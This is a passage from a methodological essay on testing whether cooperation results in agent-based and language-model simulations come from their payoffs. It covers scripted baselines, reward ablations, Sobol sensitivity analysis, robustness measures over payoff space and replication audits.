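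Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod's 2006 model of ethnocentrism, the tendency to favour one's own group, passes this check. Its agents live on a 50-by-50 grid, and each carries one of four tags. An agent has one rule for neighbours with its own tag and another for everyone else, so there are four possible strategies. Ethnocentric agents help only their own group, humanitarian agents help everybody, selfish agents help nobody, and traitorous agents help only other groups. Each agent starts every cycle with a 12% chance of reproducing. Helping a neighbour lowers the agent's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbour's by 3. Offspring appear on an empty square next to the parent. Ethnocentric agents eventually make up about three quarters of the population.

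Suppose neighbours were instead a random sample of the population. An agent whose four neighbours all help it has a 24% chance of reproducing if it helps nobody and a 20% chance if it helps all four. If none of them help it, the chances are 12% and 8%. Helping nobody always gives a chance 4 percentage points higher than helping all four, so helping should die out. Kaznatcheev and Shultz, in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One's Children Close Fuels It*, found the same in simulations where offspring landed on random squares. The payoffs alone therefore don't produce the cooperation in this model.

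A hand calculation that leaves out space, chance and learning can't predict what happens when a simulation includes them. Kaznatcheev and Shultz note that the formulas Ohtsuki and Nowak derived for random networks don't apply to a grid with empty squares, so only simulation can show what happens there. The calculation is still useful for testing the program, because a modeller can run the code under the same simplified conditions and compare the output with the exact answer.

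### Replacing the agents with simple scripts

Another quick check is to run agents that follow a fixed rule, such as always cooperating, always defecting or choosing at random, in the same environment. If agents that can't use the mechanism credited with the result still produce it, the result comes from the environment or the payoffs. Downes and colleagues used this check to show that a final stock of 30 units was no evidence of restraint, since programs that always took the maximum also ended with 30 units in stock.

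Scripted players also provide reference points for interpreting the outcome measure. Suppose a study trains agents on Axelrod's payoffs, finds that they average 2.2 points a round, and describes this as partial cooperation because mutual defection would earn only 1. Two players who choose each move by coin toss average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25 points, so the trained agents may have learned nothing.

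A script that matches the average doesn't prove that the agents follow the same rule. Scripts also rule out only the explanations the tester thought of, so a slightly more elaborate script might reproduce a result that none of the tested ones did.

### Removing reward terms

In an ablation, the modeller switches off each added reward term separately and in every combination, as in the pot game with its bonus and reputation system. Three terms require 8 versions, and five require 32. The modeller must retrain learning agents for each version, because agents trained with a term may keep behaving as if it were still there.

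Removing a term also changes the size of the total reward, which can affect how an agent learns even if the behaviour the term rewarded was irrelevant. A modeller can control for this by replacing the term with a reward of the same average size that doesn't depend on what the agent does. If agents still cooperate after one of these changes but not the other, the size of the reward is part of the explanation.

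Ablating added reward terms can't reveal an incentive built into the environment's own reward, such as the bonus for hunting together in Wolfpack.

The same method works for components other than rewards. Kaznatcheev and Shultz ran Hammond and Axelrod's model with and without tags, and with offspring placed either next to their parents or at random. They did this at six levels of benefit, with 30 runs of 1,000 cycles for each combination:

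| | Offspring placed at random | Offspring placed next to parents |
|---|---|---|
| **No tags** | No cooperation | Cooperation appears, then usually declines |
| **Tags** | No cooperation | Cooperation appears and lasts |

Cooperation appeared only when offspring stayed close to their parents, which makes neighbours likely to share a strategy. Tags became important after about 300 cycles, when the grid had filled up and clusters of cooperators ran into clusters of selfish agents. Kaznatcheev and Shultz conclude that tags maintain cooperation but don't create it. Someone who removed only the tags and looked only at the end of the run could have concluded that tags produced all the cooperation.

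The effect of the tags depended on the payoffs. Removing them changed the share of cooperative interactions by over 40 percentage points when the benefit of being helped was twice the cost of helping, but by less than 10 points when the benefit was four times the cost. An ablation at only one of these settings would have made tags look either essential or almost irrelevant, so ablations are worth repeating at several payoff settings.

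### Changing one payoff at a time

Sensitivity analysis usually starts with one-at-a-time tests, in which the modeller changes one input and keeps the others at their original values. These tests are easy to run and interpret. If the modeller tries a wide range of values for each input, a plot of the results also shows whether the outcome changes gradually or jumps.

Unfortunately, one-at-a-time tests can't detect interactions, where the effect of one payoff depends on the value of another. Take a large, well-mixed population with Axelrod's payoffs that starts with 30% cooperators and follows the replicator equation:

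| | S = 0 | S = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **T = 5** | No cooperators | One third cooperators |
| **T = 2** | No cooperators | All cooperators |

Changing payoffs one at a time can miss their combined effect. Cutting T alone produces a stag hunt, in which cooperation dies out because cooperators start as less than half the population. Raising S alone produces a snowdrift game. In these two tests, T appears to have no effect and cooperation never rises above a third. When both payoffs change, cooperating is better whatever the other player does, and everyone ends up cooperating.

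The effect of changing one payoff also depends on the starting values of the others. If the original model had used S = 2, the same cut in T would have raised cooperation from one third to 100%, and T would have looked like the most important number in the model.

### Regression and variance

A modeller has to change several inputs together to find interactions between them. In regression-based sensitivity analysis, the modeller runs the model at many combinations of input values, often chosen at random, and fits an equation that predicts the outcome from the inputs. The coefficients measure how much each input matters.

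Fitting a straight-line equation to the four outcomes above explains 83% of the variation between them, but the equation predicts that half the population, instead of a third, will cooperate when only S is raised, and that −17% will cooperate under the original payoffs. Adding a term for the product of T and S gives a perfect fit here. In larger models, nobody knows in advance which terms to add, and an outcome that jumps from extinction to full cooperation is hard to fit with any simple equation.

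Variance-based analysis, or the Sobol method, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, doesn't need a fitted equation. It measures how much the outcome varies across all the combinations and divides this variance among the inputs. The first-order index of an input X is

Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

where Y is the outcome and E[Y | X] is its average for a given value of X. It is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if one knew X. The total-order index is the share that would remain if one knew every input except X, so it includes the interactions that X takes part in.

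In the example, the four outcomes are 0, 1/3, 0 and 1. Their mean is 1/3 and their variance is 1/6. The average outcome is 0 when S is 0 and 2/3 when S is 2, and the variance of those two averages is 1/9. Dividing 1/9 by 1/6 gives S a first-order index of 67%. The averages for T are 1/6 and 1/2, which gives it an index of 17%. The remaining 17% comes from the interaction between them:

| Payoff | Effect when changed alone | First-order index | Total-order index |
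|---|---|---|---|
| T | None | 17% | 33% |
| S | 33 points | 67% | 83% |

The indices correct the impression that T doesn't matter, but they don't show how T affects cooperation. A reader couldn't work out from them that cooperation reaches 100% in one corner of the table. The indices also depend on which values the modeller tries. If T varied between 4 and 5 instead of between 2 and 5, its first-order index would fall from 17% to about 4%.

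A simulation of agents that harvest a regrowing food supply gives an idea of how the three methods work in a larger model. It has 15 inputs, and the outcome measure is the number of agents alive:

| Method | Runs | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1,650 | For 11 of the 15 inputs, the population dies out beyond some value |
| Regression | 5,000 | A straight-line equation explains less than half of the variance, and one with 606 coefficients explains 70% |
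| Sobol | 17,000 | Interactions account for more than half of the variance |

The method that needed the least computation was the only one that showed where the population collapses, but it couldn't detect the interactions. The Sobol method detected them but didn't show their effects, and many of its estimates were very uncertain even after 17,000 runs, partly because a few parameter combinations supported huge populations. In the sample of 1,000 combinations used for the regression, 14 accounted for a quarter of the variance, so an index based on variance depends heavily on rare cases.

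For most models, it therefore makes sense to first vary inputs one at a time over a wide range, and then vary together those that seem important or that theory suggests might interact. Simple games often don't need a statistical summary. If the update rule allows the modeller to fix R at 1 and P at 0, only S and T are left, and a sweep like Roca and colleagues' can cover both in small steps and show every result on a map.

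### How much of the payoff space?

Researchers often want to summarise such a map as a single number, such as the share of payoff combinations for which a result holds. This share depends on where the map ends. With R = 1 and P = 0, the prisoner's dilemmas are the games where T is above 1 and S is below 0. Suppose that S runs from −1 to 1:

| Range of T | Area of the map | Area of prisoner's dilemmas | Share |
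|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 0 to 4 | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |

A result that holds in every prisoner's dilemma and nowhere else would thus seem more robust when the modeller extends the range of T. If the modeller also requires 2R > T + S, as most authors do, the share stays at 25% on the smaller map but falls to about 19% on the larger one, though the result is the same in all of these cases.

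Grim, Au and colleagues use a measure of this kind in *Game-Theoretic Robustness in Cooperation and Prejudice Reduction*. They placed tit-for-tat and seven other simple strategies on a grid, where agents played 200 rounds with each of their eight neighbours and then copied the most successful one. They fixed R at 10, varied the other three payoffs between 0 and 20, and ran 8,000 combinations. They counted the result as holding if tit-for-tat occupied more than 90% of the grid after 100 generations, then measured the volume of payoff space where it held. That region included prisoner's dilemmas and parts of the snowdrift game.

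They introduced this measure because talk of robustness is usually vague. Hammond and Axelrod had tested their model of ethnocentrism by doubling and halving its important parameters. Grim and colleagues welcome this as a step towards a formal measure, but they object that the test depends on the original values. In the version described above, doubling the cost of helping raises it from 1 point to 2, which is still less than the benefit of 3. If the original cost had been 2 points, doubling it would have raised it to 4, more than the benefit. Doubling also has no effect on a payoff of zero, such as Axelrod's S.

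Their own measure still depends on a choice of range, and they acknowledge that a complete map would extend further. They avoid part of this problem by suggesting a comparison between results. If result A holds everywhere that result B does and in other places too, A is more robust than B, however the regions of the map are weighted. The modeller can also report the boundary of the region where a result holds, for example "The result holds whenever T is greater than S." Readers can check whether a situation they know meets that condition, and the statement remains correct if someone extends the map, as long as the result follows the same pattern there.

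### A result that survived a sweep

Artem Kaznatcheev found a boundary of this form in 2010, when he ran the ethnocentrism model across the full range of two-action games. According to Kaznatcheev and Shultz's summary in *Evolution of ethnocentrism with minimal cognition in a spatially structured population*, ethnocentrism is robust if a defector earns more than the cooperator it exploits (T > S). This condition holds in every prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift game and stag hunt. It also holds in some games where agents would earn more by cooperating with everyone. Ethnocentric agents still refused to help outsiders in those games, perhaps because refusing reduced the outsider's payoff more than their own.

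The sweep makes it unlikely that Hammond and Axelrod's particular payoffs built in the ethnocentrism, but it varied only the payoffs of the game. The original model also lets agents recognise tags and treat groups differently without any penalty, which is itself a payoff choice. Kaznatcheev added a penalty for strategies that tell groups apart, and found that ethnocentrism stopped dominating even when the penalty was small. Kaznatcheev and Shultz conclude that the necessary cognition must either carry a very small penalty or have evolved already for some other purpose.

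The result also depends on where offspring are placed. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* (2015) makes Hammond and Axelrod's assumptions about the geography of reproduction adjustable and finds that small changes affect the results. It also reports that cooperation is higher when the model has no groups. This is hard to reconcile with Kaznatcheev and Shultz's finding that tags help to maintain cooperation when benefits are low. Both findings, however, contradict the idea that cooperation in this model requires group favouritism.

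### A result that shrank

Zollman (2007) reported in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* that a community of scientists can be more reliable if its members see less of one another's results. In this kind of model, scientists choose between an established treatment and a new one, and each uses whichever she currently thinks is better. The new treatment is better, but a few unlucky trials may suggest otherwise. If all the scientists see those trials, they may all abandon the new treatment, and then nobody will collect the evidence that could correct the mistake. With fewer links between scientists, some of them never see the unlucky results, so they keep testing the new treatment.

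*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) varied the model's parameters and found that the benefit of fewer links was not robust. It occurs only in hard problems, where the two options are difficult to tell apart, according to a summary quoted in *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020).

The difference between the treatments matters so much because it determines how often results mislead scientists. If the established treatment works in 50% of cases and the new one in 50.1%, about 46% of scientists who try the new treatment on 1,000 patients will see fewer than 500 successes, so misleading results are common. If the new treatment works in 55% of cases, fewer than one scientist in 1,000 will see so few successes, so there are almost no misleading results for hiding to protect against.

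Zollman claimed only that fewer links help "in some contexts", which the sweep doesn't refute, but it does undermine any general advice to limit communication. Rosenstock and colleagues argue that only robust results from such models should guide real communities, and they call reducing links "a robustly poor recommendation". Their advice goes further than the evidence about robustness alone, because a community that knows it faces a hard problem might still benefit from fewer links. But its scientists would have to know in advance that the treatments are nearly equal, and accept the slower progress that Zollman found in less connected communities.

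### Changing the form of the payoffs

A parameter sweep changes the numbers in a payoff rule but keeps the rule's form. To test whether the result depends on that form, a modeler can write a different rule for the same situation, such as a gradual preference in place of Schelling's threshold, and run both rules over a range of strengths.

The reputation model by Ren and colleagues would be a good candidate. Its program multiplies each payoff by a number that rises with reputation, which makes a good reputation valuable as long as payoffs are positive. But a cooperator who meets a defector in the harder of their two dilemmas gets −0.3, and a good reputation makes that loss larger. If an agent with no reputation keeps half of its payoff, it loses only 0.15, whereas one with a perfect reputation loses the full 0.3.

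Adding 0.3 to all four payoffs would remove this effect without changing the order of the outcomes or the differences between them. A rule that adds a fixed amount for a good reputation, instead of multiplying, would also remove it. If cooperation stayed the same under these alternatives, readers could be more confident that it comes from rewarding reputation in general and not from this formula.

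This check can never be complete, because the number of possible formulas is unlimited. It is most informative when the alternatives differ in a way that could plausibly affect the result, as these do in how they treat losses.

### Measuring something the agents are not paid for

When the outcome measure is also the agents' reward, or closely tied to it, the modeller can add a measure that is not part of any reward but should change if the proposed mechanism is producing the result. In Calvano and colleagues' study of pricing algorithms, for example, the rival's response to a forced price cut was better evidence of collusion than the high prices.

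The new measure has to be able to change independently of the reward. In the pot game with a multiplier of 1.6, players' earnings without the bonus don't meet this requirement. Their average equals 0.6 times the share of players who contribute, whatever made them contribute. The bonus rewards contributions directly, so it raises this measure too, and the measure gives no more information about the reputation system than the contribution rate does.

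Several measures are better than one, because a change may not show up in the most obvious one. Ye and colleagues simulated a social network in which language-model agents post, repost and reply. When they rewrote the agents' personas from a list into prose, GPT-5.2 chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time but responded to the same person only 55% of the time. A comparison of action types alone would have shown almost no effect from the wording.

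This check can support a mechanism or cast doubt on it, but it doesn't show which payoff is responsible if something is wrong. It is also easy to misuse, because a modeller who records 20 measures will probably find one that looks favourable. It is best to choose the measures before running the simulation.

### Independent replication

*Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes errors from artefacts. An error is a mismatch between what the program does and what the modeller believes it does. An artefact is a result that comes from an assumption the modeller wrongly considers unimportant. An artefact can occur even when the program works exactly as intended, so checking the code will not find it. A built-in result is usually an artefact, although a bonus that the code awards by accident would be an error.

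The best way to find errors is for someone else to write the program again from the published description, preferably in another language, and compare the two. This also exposes decisions that the description leaves out. Edmonds and Hales found this way that the treatment of ties affected the tag model. Van de Rijt and colleagues could trust their failure to reproduce Bruch and Mare's result because two separately written programs agreed.

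An exact replication copies the payoffs along with everything else. If a bonus of 0.7 caused the cooperation in the original, it will cause it again in the copy, and the successful replication may increase confidence in the wrong explanation. A replication tests the payoffs only if the second team then changes them, as Galán and Izquierdo did after rebuilding Axelrod's norms models. Reproducing the original results first is still worthwhile, because any later difference must then come from the changed payoffs and not from a mistake in the copy.

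### How much checking is enough?

Few researchers can afford every check. In their May 2026 paper, Ye and colleagues propose that the amount of checking should depend on what the authors want to claim. They wrote their proposal for simulations with language models, but most of it would apply to other kinds of agents too:

| Purpose of the simulation | What the authors should test |
|---|---|
| Exploring what might happen | That the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model |
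| Explaining why something happens | Also the agents, their memory, the rules of interaction, the environment and the measures |
| Advising on policy | The most demanding tests, because readers may take the results as predictions |

They would also ask for more checks when the stakes are high or the simulation is open-ended. They recommend starting with the test closest to the claimed mechanism, trying several values instead of two, and using more than one model family before making claims about language models in general.

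Their audit has five steps. Researchers state the claim, list the changes they could make, and register in advance which ones they will test and how they will decide whether the claim survives. They then report how much the results changed and restrict the claim to the conditions under which it held. The verdict can be "robust", "scope-limited", "implementation-sensitive" or "inconclusive".

Which of these applies depends on whether the change is relevant to the claim. Laying out the same persona as a list shouldn't matter, but it caused a large shift in GPT-5.2's cooperation, which makes a claim about cooperation implementation-sensitive. Changing who is connected to whom in a social network is relevant because it describes a different society. In the May paper, the share of interactions between agents on the same side of a debate was 46% in the network where like-minded agents were least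 connected, compared with about 54% in two others. This difference limits the scope of a claim about echo chambers but doesn't discredit it.

A payoff change can keep the game within the scope of the claim or take it outside. Suppose the claim is that reputation sustains cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas. If cooperation disappears when T falls from 5 to 4 and the other payoffs stay at Axelrod's values, that is evidence against the claim, because both matrices are prisoner's dilemmas and the claim applies to both. If cooperation disappears only in the stag hunt, the claim stands, because it covers only prisoner's dilemmas.

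However, the scheme's checklist has no category for payoffs, although it includes an agent's goals under the agent's specification. Its 13 categories range from the choice of model to the order of the instructions. A study could therefore work through all of them without changing any payoffs, and Ye and colleagues used Axelrod's payoffs throughout their own prisoner's dilemma tests. Researchers who use the checklist should add payoffs as a separate category.

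Passing an audit once may also not be enough. In May, Ye and colleagues reported that GPT-5.2's social network was sensitive to the number of recommended posts agents saw, but not to how often agents were active. In October they reported the opposite. Their setup may have changed in between, in which case whether each factor mattered depended on details that neither paper treats as important.

### Cost, and who chooses the tests

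Checking payoffs thoroughly can take a lot of computation. Trying five values for each of the four payoffs makes 625 combinations. With 30 runs of each, a ten-round game between two language models requires 375,000 decisions. Fixing R and P would reduce this to 15,000, but that works only if the agents ignore the scale of the payoffs and any constant added to them, and the models that Han and colleagues tested did respond to the scale. For simple programmed agents, the same number of runs might take minutes, so computing time is rarely a good reason to skip the full check.

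Ye and colleagues answer the objection about the burden of testing by pointing out that exploratory work needs only light testing. They also ask authors to list what they did not test, so that other researchers can fill the gaps. This is reasonable, but researchers may still be tempted to call a study exploratory in the methods section and draw policy conclusions in the abstract.

A more serious objection is that testers choose what to vary, just as modellers choose the payoffs. A team that wants its result to hold up can pick changes it expects to be harmless, or a range that stops just before the values that would change the result. In the pot game, varying the multiplier looked thorough but left the bonus untested. Registering the tests in advance prevents researchers from hiding the ones that failed, but they can still choose tests that are easy to pass.

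It helps if someone other than the modeller chooses the alternative payoffs. The most damaging tests of the tag model, the metanorms model and the claim that segregation needs a threshold all came from researchers who had not built the original. Modellers could ask a sceptic to name the alternative payoffs before the first run, and publish their code so that later critics can easily try others.

They could also search directly for the smallest payoff change that reverses the headline result, instead of sampling a range of payoffs. In the game that Tirapongprasert and colleagues used, raising T from 5 to just above 5.1 is enough to reverse the result for cooperation with tit-for-tat. On Nowak and May's grid, raising P from 0 to just above 0.075 stops cooperators from advancing along a straight border. The tester still decides which payoffs the search may change, but a reader who knows something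 about the real situation can judge whether a change of that size is plausible.
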